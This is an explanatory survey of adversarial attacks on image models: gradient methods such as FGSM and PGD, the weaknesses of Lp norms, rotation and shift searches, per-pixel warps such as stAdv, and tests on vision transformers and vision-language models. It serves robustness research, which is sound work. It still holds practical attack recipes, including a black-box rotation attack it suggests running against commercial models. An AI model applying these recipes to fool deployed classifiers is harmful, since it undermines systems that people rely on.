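# Adversarial attacks beyond pixel noise: rotated and warped images, altered audio and substituted words

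## Adversarial examples and the limits of measuring them by pixel noise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would judge it as before. The change is called a perturbation. For example, a photograph of a panda with faint noise added still shows a panda, but an image classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list, may label it a gibbon. According to a taxonomy of attacks by the US standards institute, NIST (2025), researchers were fooling spam filters with altered e-mails in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found a way to compute such inputs for neural networks.

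Most research since then has dealt with adding small numbers to an image's pixels. But an attacker can also tilt the image, mix a sound into a recording or swap a word in a sentence. People who attack real systems seem to prefer cruder methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which investigators reviewed 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing noise.

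### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can compute its gradients (explained below). In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a score for every label or just the top label. White-box attacks make a strong assumption about what the attacker knows, but they test a model against the worst case. Black-box attacks are closer to practice and can be fast. According to NIST, recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who doesn't know the model's parameters can also run a white-box attack on a substitute model and try the result on the real one, which often works.

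A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong output, say "gibbon". An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output and is therefore easier.

Papers report results in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right after the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an untargeted attack on those 900 makes it mislabel 720. The success rate is 80% (720 of 900). The after-attack accuracy is 18% (180 of 1,000), because it also counts the 100 pictures the classifier mislabeled before the attack.

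Both figures depend on how strong the attack was. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks harder to attack, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image. After-attack accuracy is therefore an upper bound on how well a model withstands attack, because a stronger attack could lower it, and establishing a lower bound requires a proof.

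### Following the gradient

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, while a white-box attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise it. To choose those adjustments, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient has one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes all of these numbers.

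The simplest use of this gradient is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient. Suppose a toy image has three pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A classifier computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ and labels the image "cat" if the score is positive. The score is 0.9, which a logistic function turns into a 71% probability of "cat". The correct label is "cat", so the loss is 0.34. The gradient is (−0.87, 0.58, −0.29), with signs (−, +, −). With ε = 0.2, the new image is (0.3, 0.6, 0.0). The score falls to −0.3, the loss rises to 0.85 and the classifier no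 longer labels the image "cat".

A change of 0.2 is easy to see. Real images need a much smaller change because they have far more pixels. The step shifted the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this shift as εmn, for n inputs with weights of average size m. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 values, so with an average weight of 0.01, an ε of 0.007 would shift a linear score by almost 19. Random noise of the same size does little because its effects on the score mostly cancel. In their 2014 tests, the error rate of a simple logistic classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on digits that people could still read.

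A deep network is not linear, so the best direction changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α, computes the gradient afresh each time, and after each step returns to the allowed range:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for that return, called the projection. In the toy image with α = 0.15, the first pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.35, and a second step would take it to 0.2. The allowed range is 0.5 ± 0.2, so the projection moves it back to 0.3. Because the toy classifier is linear, PGD ends where FGSM did. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave evidence that this search is reliable. For each of five test images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points inside the allowed range. The runs ended in many different places, but at nearly the same loss. They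 conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence covers only pixel noise on small images, so the same may not hold for other kinds of change.

Cross-entropy is not the only loss worth climbing. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks, found cross-entropy the worst, and settled on what others call the margin loss:

f(x′) = max(M(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

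Zₜ is the logit of the target label t, its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. M is the largest logit among all other labels, and κ is the lead the attacker wants the target to have. The attacker minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times f. Suppose "cat" has logit 4.0, the target "dog" has 2.5, and κ is 0, so f = 1.5. If brightening one pixel by one unit would raise "cat" by 3 and lower "dog" by 2, f has a slope of 5 in that pixel. Darkening the pixel by 0.1 gives logits of 3.7 and 2.7, and f drops to 1.0. After two more such steps, the labels tie at 3.1 and f reaches zero, so only the perturbation's size is left to minimise.

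Cross-entropy did badly because probabilities are almost flat around a confidently classified image. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original and about one half near the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore much too large later in it. Logits change almost linearly between the two points, so the same constant works throughout the search. For an untargeted attack, the attacker pushes the correct label's logit below the largest of the others.

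### Where Lp norms go wrong

All of these attacks need a limit on the perturbation, and the usual one is an Lp norm. For a perturbation v with entries vᵢ,

‖v‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, which ε bounds in FGSM. L0, by convention, counts the changed pixels.

Sliding a 32-by-32-pixel checkerboard of one-pixel squares sideways by one pixel, with the pattern continuing at the edge, leaves it looking the same but turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L-infinity distance between the two images is therefore 1, the L0 distance 1,024 and the L2 distance 32, each the largest value possible. Photographs give slightly less extreme results. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small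 photographs that others had slightly rotated and shifted. In each, at least one pixel value had changed by 0.87 or more out of a possible 1, and at least 3,010 of 3,072 values had changed.

A small distance under these norms also doesn't guarantee that two pictures look the same. Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label small images. Each person saw only one of three versions: the originals, ordinary adversarial examples built to fool a network, or images about as far from the originals as those examples but built to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct answers.

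| Limit on the change | Originals | Built to fool the network | Built to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4 to 5% of pixels (handwritten digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: distance 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The images were thumbnails and the limits were generous, since 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits might make it impossible to fool people. Still, the table shows that two images at the same distance from the original can look very different.

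Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested every value of p at once in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* Participants turned up the strength of a perturbation until they could just see it. One version changed 288 red values scattered over a photograph of a cat, and another changed 288 red values around the cat's eyes. When both versions change the same number of values by the same amount, they are equally far from the original under any Lp norm. If people noticed changes at a fixed distance, they would have stopped at the same strength both times, but the median was 62 brightness steps for the scattered dots and 37 for the eyes. The study had only 42 attentive participants and three photographs, and people could go back to the original, which a real inspector may not have. Still, one clear mismatch is enough to rule out every Lp norm as a measure of what people notice.

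Other formulas can also disagree with human perception. In tests by Sharif and colleagues, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness, gave a slightly rotated image of a horse only 0.36 out of 1 but gave a pair of portraits with different faces 0.95. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead bounded attacks by LPIPS, a distance that feeds both images through a neural network and compares the activity in its layers, with weights fitted to human judgements. But neural networks can themselves be attacked, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reported that imperceptible changes often reverse the results of such measures without changing human judgements. The more recent *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a lower LPIPS value as lower measured distortion, not as evidence that people cannot see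 the change.

*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that Lp norms are still widely used. They take little compute, can be calculated exactly, and make it easy to project a perturbation back within a set limit. But a robustness score applies to the norm and limit used to measure it, and perhaps to nothing else. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluated 30 defences and found that a high rank under one norm does not imply a high rank under the others, and that rankings at a single limit can miss changes that appear at other limits.

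The problem is worse with text. Inserting "not" into "the film is good" adds only one word but reverses the meaning, so a classifier should change its answer. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* to show why counting edits is no substitute for judging meaning.

### A form that covers every attack

Rotations, warps, added sounds and swapped words all fit one formula. Let T(x; p) be the altered version of the input x, where p now stands for whatever the attacker can adjust (it has nothing to do with the p in "Lp"), and let S be the set of permitted settings. The attacker solves

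maximise L(T(x; p), y) over all p in S

For pixel noise, T(x; p) = x + p, where p has one adjustable number per pixel and S is the set of perturbations whose norm is at most ε. For a rotation, p is an angle. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) uses the general form T(x; p) with an angle and two shifts as its three parameters. Targeted attacks also fit this framework, with the attacker maximising the negative of the margin loss.

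To climb this loss by gradient, the attacker needs its slope in each parameter pⱼ. Writing x′ for T(x; p), the chain rule gives

∂L/∂pⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂x′ᵢ) · (∂x′ᵢ/∂pⱼ)

The first factor is the input gradient described earlier, which takes white-box access to compute. The second is how much each pixel or sample of the altered input changes when the attacker changes pⱼ slightly. For pixel noise, it is 1 for the pixel in question and 0 for all others, so it can be ignored. For any other transformation, it must exist and be informative, which requires a differentiable path from the loss back to p. Replacing one word with another is a discrete change with no intermediate values, so the path is not differentiable at that step.

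Dimming the toy image illustrates the rule. Let T(x; p) = p · x, where p is a single brightness factor that starts at 1. Each pixel changes in proportion to its original value, so the slope of the loss is (−0.87)(0.5) + (0.58)(0.4) + (−0.29)(0.2), or about −0.26. Lowering p raises the loss, so the attacker should darken the picture. But the score is 0.9p, which stays positive for every p above zero. The attack fails even though the gradient is correct, because changing brightness alone cannot produce the images that changing the three pixels separately could.

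An attack is defined by what the attacker adjusts, how they search for a setting that fools the model, and which changes count as leaving the input the same to a person. For pixel noise, the standard choices are the pixel values, projected gradient descent (PGD) and an Lp norm. For other transformations, the choice of S, the set of allowed changes, determines what counts as unchanged, so the reported success rate depends on it. If S is too wide, the attack is credited with fooling the model on inputs that people would also judge differently, and if it is too narrow, the attack misses altered inputs that would fool the model but not a person.

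## Attacks that rotate and shift an image

An attacker who can only rotate and shift an image chooses three numbers: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. Pixel noise can have hundreds of thousands. With so few numbers to choose, the attacker can try hundreds of combinations, which works much better than following the gradient.

### Reading between the pixels

Engstrom and colleagues measured positions from the centre of the image and moved the pixel at (u, v) to

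(u′, v′) = R(θ) · (u, v) + (δu, δv)

R(θ) is the rotation matrix with first row (cos θ, −sin θ) and second row (sin θ, cos θ), so u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu and v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv. For example, with an angle of 30° and a shift of (3, 0.4), the point (10, 0) rotates to (8.66, 5) and then shifts to (11.66, 5.40).

Pixels have whole-number coordinates, so there is no pixel at (11.66, 5.40). Image software handles this by working backwards, computing which point in the original to read for each pixel of the new image. This backward map has the same form, with the angle reversed and the shift adjusted, so the same numbers can illustrate it. For example, the new pixel at (10, 0) might read from (11.66, 5.40) in the original.

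Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. For a reading point (x, y), the pixel at (m, n) gets the weight (1 − |x − m|) · (1 − |y − n|), so nearer pixels count for more. The brightness values here are invented.

| Pixel | Weight | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 5) | 0.34 × 0.60 = 0.204 | 0.2 |
| (12, 5) | 0.66 × 0.60 = 0.396 | 0.8 |
| (11, 6) | 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.136 | 0.3 |
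| (12, 6) | 0.66 × 0.40 = 0.264 | 0.5 |

The weights add up to 1, and the new pixel gets a brightness of 0.53.

The weights change smoothly as the reading point moves, so the brightness has a slope. Moving the point to the right shifts weight from the two pixels in column 11 to their neighbours in column 12, so the slope in x is 0.60 × (0.8 − 0.2) + 0.40 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.44. Likewise, the slope in y is 0.34 × (0.3 − 0.2) + 0.66 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.164. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues derived these slopes in *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) for a module that learns to crop and straighten a network's input. Engstrom and colleagues used the same module to tilt images until the network failed.

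The attacker needs the slope of the pixel's brightness with respect to the angle. At 30°, increasing the angle moves this reading point by −5 in x and 8.66 in y per radian. The brightness therefore changes by 0.44 × (−5) + (−0.164) × 8.66 = −3.62 per radian, or about −0.063 per degree. This slope is the pixel's second factor in the previous section's chain rule for the slope of the loss with respect to the angle. For the slopes with respect to δu and δv, the pixel's second factors are 0.44 and −0.164.

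### Three ways to search

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. They attacked classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, 32 by 32) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes, here 299 by 299), all standard datasets. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. They filled the uncovered parts of the frame with black. A 30° rotation is easy to see, but it doesn't change the correct label.

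They searched this range in three ways:

- **Gradient steps.** Starting from a random setting, the attacker takes 200 steps of PGD on the three parameters. Each step is 1% of a parameter's range, so the search could cross the whole range twice. This is a white-box attack.
- **Grid.** The attacker tries every combination of 5 sideways shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 775 transformations, with the angles 2° apart. The attack succeeds if any of them fools the model.
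- **Worst-of-10.** The attacker draws ten random settings and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

The grid and worst-of-10 attacks need no gradients, so someone who can only query the model can run them. A grid wouldn't work for pixel noise, because even two options for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would give more combinations than any computer could test.

The table shows the accuracy of the standard models, which were convolutional networks from the late 2010s. These networks slide the same small filters across the whole picture.

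| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as a single random transformation. Ten random tries reduced it far more, and the grid search brought the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy close to zero. Even the grid search gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a model may fail at an angle between two grid points.

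The gap in success between ten random tries and the full grid of 775 depends on how common the harmful transformations are. If a fifth of all transformations of an image fool the model, ten random draws have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is about 10%. Engstrom and colleagues found that only a few of the grid's transformations were harmful for most images, but 20% or more were harmful for a sizeable minority. Worst-of-10 finds a harmful transformation for most of that minority, and the grid search also finds one for many of the other images.

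Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the grid was 66.2% with shifts alone, 24.7% with rotations alone and 2.8% with both. The ImageNet figures were 60.4%, 45.0% and 31.4%. Shifts may have done less harm partly because standard training on these two datasets includes random crops, which move the object around the frame. An ImageNet network trained without the crops had only 16.5% accuracy under the full grid.

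### Missing corners and added noise

Rotating a picture inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners and leaves black wedges, so the classifier might fail because part of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that no part of it could leave the frame, and trained new networks on these padded images. The grid still cut accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost corners can't explain the failures.

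The attack also works without the black wedges, which could themselves confuse a network. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture, and the grid attack still cut accuracy to 5.4%. The filling does matter to networks trained on rotated images, though. One trained on rotations with black wedges kept 59.9% accuracy under a grid attack with black wedges but only 40.6% when the attack used mirrored edges, so part of what it had learned was specific to the black filling.

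Resistance to pixel noise doesn't carry over to rotation. When a grid search picked the worst rotation and shift for each image, an MNIST network trained against L-infinity noise had 1.2% accuracy, compared with 26.0% for the standard network. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network did slightly better than the standard one, with 6.0% accuracy compared with 2.8%.

Engstrom and colleagues also combined the two attacks by running PGD on the pixels of images that they had rotated and shifted. The losses in accuracy roughly added up. For example, if noise alone lowers a classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and rotation alone lowers it by 30, the combination would lower it by close to 50. The drop would be little more than 30 points if both attacks fooled the same images. The two attacks therefore seem to exploit largely separate weaknesses, so testing a classifier against one reveals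 little about its robustness to the other.

### Why following the gradient does worst

For pixel noise, PGD runs from many different starting points end at nearly the same loss, as the previous section described. Engstrom and colleagues plotted how the loss changes with rotation and sideways shift for a few random images from each dataset. The plots had many separate peaks, most of them low, and a search that climbs the nearest peak gets stuck there. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but wide flat areas, where the gradient is near zero and gives the search no direction. Another plot, which marked every angle that fooled the classifier on each of 50 images, showed that a classifier could fail at one angle, classify the image correctly a few degrees further on and then fail again.

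Engstrom and colleagues suspect that these peaks are a bigger obstacle when there are few parameters. This is plausible, because a search gets stuck where no direction raises the loss, and a search over rotations and shifts has only three directions to try, compared with thousands for a search over pixels.

Interpolation probably also makes gradient search harder. The rate at which each output pixel changes with the angle of rotation depends only on the four input pixels around the point it is read from. In a 299-pixel image, a 1° rotation moves a point at the middle of an edge by 2.6 pixels, so its value then comes from four different pixels. Near the edges, the gradient therefore describes the loss over only a fraction of a degree, while the search has to cover 60°.

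The gradient search seems to have achieved nothing on CIFAR-10. It started from random settings, where accuracy averaged 60.9%, and ended at 62.7%. A faulty search could also explain such poor gradient results, but the same search cut accuracy to 33.2% on the CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel noise, compared with 58.3% at random settings. The search can evidently climb when the loss has a suitable shape. Even on that network, worst-of-10 did better with a twentieth as many tries, cutting accuracy to 19.4%.

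*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers a more systematic alternative called GeoRobust, which searches globally over rotations, shifts and changes of scale. GeoRobust treats the permitted settings as a box, cuts the box into thirds and queries the model at the centre of each piece. It then keeps cutting the pieces that could still contain the worst setting, given the losses so far and how steeply the loss might change inside each piece. If that steepness has a limit, the search will come within a small tolerance of the true worst case after finitely many queries. On an ImageNet network, it took a few seconds per image.

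Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, compared GeoRobust with gradient and random search on a system that estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of a runway. Because the system outputs a position rather than a class, they counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure. With the roll angle as the only parameter, gradient search did no better than random search on 100 images, at limits from 2° to 30°. When they added contrast as a second parameter, gradient search did worse than random search. GeoRobust found the most failures at every limit. The gradient in this system has to pass through a detector and then a geometric solver, which is a particularly long path, so the result can't show that rotation alone makes gradient search ineffective. It is consistent, though, with what Engstrom and colleagues found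 on classifiers years earlier.

### The smallest turn that changes the label

The earlier *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's answer, rather than for the worst transformation within a fixed range. The larger the transformation needed to change the answer, the more robust the classifier is on that image.

Finding the smallest transformation requires a single measure that covers both rotations, in degrees, and shifts, in pixels. Fawzi and Frossard broke the movement into tiny steps, added up the L2 change at each step and took the length of the shortest route from the original to the transformed image. Dividing this length, called the geodesic distance, by the L2 norm of the original image makes scores comparable between images. The direct L2 distance between the two images doesn't work because it can stop growing while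 the movement continues. For example, once a small white bar on a black background has moved just clear of its old position, sliding it right across the frame and turning it as well would not increase the distance.

Their method lays a grid over the possible transformations, with points half a pixel and 9° apart. It queries the classifier at each point in order of distance from the untouched image and stops when the label first changes. The method needs no gradients, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters.

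The scores showed that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. On MNIST, a convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7% and a classifier built on fixed wave-like filters had 0.8%, but their robustness scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network lowered the error rate only from 25.0% to 22.7% but greatly raised the robustness score. The change that fooled the three-layer network was hardly visible in images with average or lower scores.

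Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with gradient steps so that the measure could handle large networks. The ordinary loss gradient points towards images that no rotation or shift can produce, so their method, ManiFool, projects it onto the changes that transformations can make:

u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇f

f is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score, and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Each column of J records how every pixel changes when one parameter changes slightly. The vector u is the combination of small rotations and shifts whose effect on the pixels is closest to the step given by the pixel gradient. ManiFool transforms the image accordingly, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the predicted label changes. It does this for several rival labels and keeps the smallest transformation.

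Gradients worked well this time. On 1,000 MNIST digits, the transformations ManiFool found to fool the classifier were on average only 1% to 9% longer than those found by Fawzi and Frossard's grid method. For rotations combined with shifts, ManiFool took 3.6 seconds per image, while the grid method took 23.9.

The two findings are compatible because the searches have different goals. ManiFool only has to reach the nearest point where the label changes, and a local slope can guide it there. Engstrom and colleagues wanted the worst setting anywhere in a wide range, which may lie several peaks away. The comparison with the grid method also covered only MNIST digits, where the gradient search of Engstrom and colleagues came closest to worst-of-10. It therefore can't show whether they were right to doubt how near ManiFool gets to the true minimum on harder images.

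Kanbak and colleagues also used 5,000 photographs to measure how large a transformation it took to fool well-known ImageNet networks. Deeper networks in the same family took larger transformations to fool, but this pattern did not always hold between families, since the 18-layer ResNet was easier to fool than the 16-layer VGG network.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which split an image into square patches and combine information from all of them. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used GeoRobust to test 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers and convolutional networks. Models with more parameters held up better against the worst combination of rotation, shift and scaling, and extra depth helped more than extra width, though a correlation across 18 models doesn't prove that size is the cause.

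The most direct recent test, in *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025), covers only shifts. Michaeli and Soudry tried every shift on a grid and counted an image as correct only if the model got it right at all of them. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for XCiT-Small, a small vision transformer, and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the even smaller XCiT-Nano. Pixels that left one side of the frame re-entered on the other, so the image lost no information, much as on the black canvas. A shift hurts these models partly because it changes which part of the picture falls into which patch. Michaeli and Soudry redesigned the layers to remove such effects, and the accuracy of their version of XCiT-Small fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%.

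Real cameras don't wrap pictures around, so Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated a slight camera movement, in which new scenery enters at the edge. In 11% of cases, a one-pixel movement could still fool models designed to withstand wrap-around shifts. A one-pixel shift also significantly changed the internal representation of about 40% of test images in large models such as DINOv2 and an open version of CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions. A changed representation doesn't always lead to a wrong label. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) had already reported that one fixed, imperceptible change fooled the networks of its time in 30% of cases.

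The recent evidence on rotation is weaker. *What DINO saw* (2026) fed rotated images to DINOv2, rotated the resulting features back and used them to outline the objects in each picture. The overlap with the correct outlines fell from 0.76 to 0.46 after a 90-degree rotation, but stayed at 0.76 after a wrap-around shift. This shows that a large modern model can depend heavily on pictures being upright. However, 90 degrees is three times the largest rotation Engstrom and colleagues allowed, and the test used one fixed angle instead of searching for the most damaging one.

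### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested such models on rotation, but most tested whether the model can recognise or reason about the rotation itself. An adversarial attack tests whether rotation makes the model get something else wrong. A model may pass either test and fail the other, for example by correctly naming the angle of a tilted dog but getting its breed wrong.

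In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models 350 pictures and asked whether each had been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised upright pictures almost perfectly, but none could reliably tell 90° from 270°. Three human evaluators, who saw a subset of the pictures, averaged above 97% at every orientation. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found a similar gap for objects that turn between two views. Nine open models noticed the rotation 84.2% of the time on average, but scored only 37.1% and 39.2% on two tasks that asked them to judge its size, where guessing would score 33.3%. Proprietary models did better but followed the same pattern.

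In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell that one picture was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true copies among photographs but only 70% among handwritten characters from 50 scripts. They also tested several image encoders, the parts of such models that process pictures, by comparing the features each computed for upright and rotated characters. The features stayed similar up to about 30° and diverged beyond that. This is mildly reassuring for small tilts, but average similarity can be high even when one angle is bad, and an attacker looks for that angle.

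Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, mainly test whether models can predict what a picture would show after a half turn. They contrast this with robustness tests, where the model sees the turned picture. As a control, they also showed nine models the original and turned versions of 68 pictures and asked about the content. Accuracy was 12 to 19 percentage points lower on the turned versions. This drop does not necessarily show poor robustness, because they had chosen pictures whose meaning can change when turned, such as drawings that show one thing upright and another upside down. The correct answer could therefore change too, and the turned pictures may have been harder to read.

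None of these four studies searched for the small tilt or shift that does the most damage to an ordinary answer, so their low scores do not measure accuracy under attack. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) also notes that researchers have studied the robustness of vision-language models less systematically than that of image classifiers. A worst-of-10 test would supply the missing measurement, and it needs only ten queries per picture and no access to the model's parameters. Anyone could run it on a commercial model with 1,000 labelled photographs and 10,000 queries.

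## Attacks that warp an image pixel by pixel

A rotation moves every pixel according to the same three numbers. An attacker can instead give each pixel its own displacement, which bends the picture slightly in many places. For a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, the attacker chooses 2,048 numbers, two per pixel. Following the gradient works very well here, although it did badly for rotations.

### How stAdv works

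The best-known attack of this kind is stAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. The attacker does not edit brightness values directly but changes where the new image reads them. A flow field f lists one displacement (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ) for each pixel i of the new image, and the pixel takes its value from that point in the original:

x′ᵢ = x(uᵢ + Δuᵢ, vᵢ + Δvᵢ)

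The point usually lies between pixels, so stAdv uses bilinear interpolation, as the rotation attacks do. The loss therefore has a slope in every displacement. The attacker looks for the flow field that minimises

L_adv(f) + τ · L_flow(f)

L_adv is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which reaches zero when the target label draws level with its strongest rival. L_flow is a smoothness penalty with weight τ, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0.05. Without it, neighbouring pixels could read from unrelated places and the picture would break up into speckle. The penalty is the total variation of the flow, which adds up how much each pixel's displacement differs from those of its neighbours:

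L_flow(f) = Σₚ Σ_q √((Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)²)

Here p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the displacement (0.3, 0.4), so each reads from a point half a pixel away. Their displacements are the same, so the penalty for this pair is zero. If one displacement changes to (−0.3, −0.4), each pixel still reads from half a pixel away, but in opposite directions. The components now differ by 0.6 and 0.8, and the penalty is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The double sum counts the pair once from each side, so with τ = 0.05 it adds 0.1 to the objective. Leaving other neighbours aside, this change lowers the objective only if it reduces the margin loss by more than 0.1.

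The penalty depends only on differences between the movements of neighbouring pixels, so sliding the whole image sideways adds nothing, however far it moves. Rotation is penalised heavily. If each pixel has up to four neighbours, rotating a 32-by-32 image by just 1° adds about 3.5 to the objective. stAdv therefore favours local bends over the rotations described in the previous section.

Xiao and colleagues minimised the objective with L-BFGS, a method that uses gradients from recent steps to estimate how the gradient is changing. The flows were largest along edges, because changing where a pixel takes its colour from has no effect within a patch of even colour.

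The attack almost always made the network predict the target label. On CIFAR-10, the targeted success rate was 99.6% against a small residual network and 98.8% against one with about a hundred times as many parameters. On MNIST, it was at least 99.95% against each of three networks. All of these results come from white-box attacks on networks without defences.

### Whether people notice the warp

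To test how natural the results looked, Xiao and colleagues made 600 images, showed people each photograph beside its warped version for two seconds, and then asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 judgements, 93 people chose the warped image 47% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference.

Two seconds is a short viewing time, and a slightly bent picture can look realistic and still differ visibly from the original. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) gave 77 people unlimited time and asked whether the picture on the right was the same as the one on the left or a slightly distorted version of it.

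| Picture on the right | Judged the same |
|---|---|
| Identical copy | 87.0% |
| Warped in colour only | 77.5% |
| Warped by stAdv | 50.5% |

Their own attack, chroma-shift, splits an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels and warps only the colour. People are less sensitive to distorted colour than to distorted brightness, so the attack needs no smoothness penalty. It fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 98.1% of images, or 88.8% when shifts were limited to less than one pixel in either direction. These figures exclude the 15% of test images that had too little colour for the attack. Converting every image to greyscale is an obvious defence, but it lowered the network's accuracy on unattacked images from 93.7% to 86.3%.

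*SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) confined the warp to the most prominent object in the picture and enlarged the region only if the attack failed. Participants in its study had 100 seconds per image and could zoom in. They picked out more than 90% of the stAdv images as modified but judged 89% of the SSTA images to be unmodified. Both attacks also fooled two vision transformers, a newer architecture, on every image.

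Both later studies compared stAdv with the researchers' own method, and the chroma-shift study used only ten photographs. But both found that people who look closely often spot stAdv's warps. The 47% figure is better evidence that the images look real at a glance than that they hold up under close inspection.

### Putting a limit on the warp

stAdv weighs the warp against the loss but sets no maximum, so its success rates include images however far they bent. This matters because a large enough warp can change what a picture shows. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, noticed that their attack had curved the top of a handwritten 4 so that it looked more like a 9. *AutoFFS* (2026) even puts this to use in planning facial feminisation surgery, by warping a scan until a group of classifiers assigns it to the target class. There, a real change of shape is the point.

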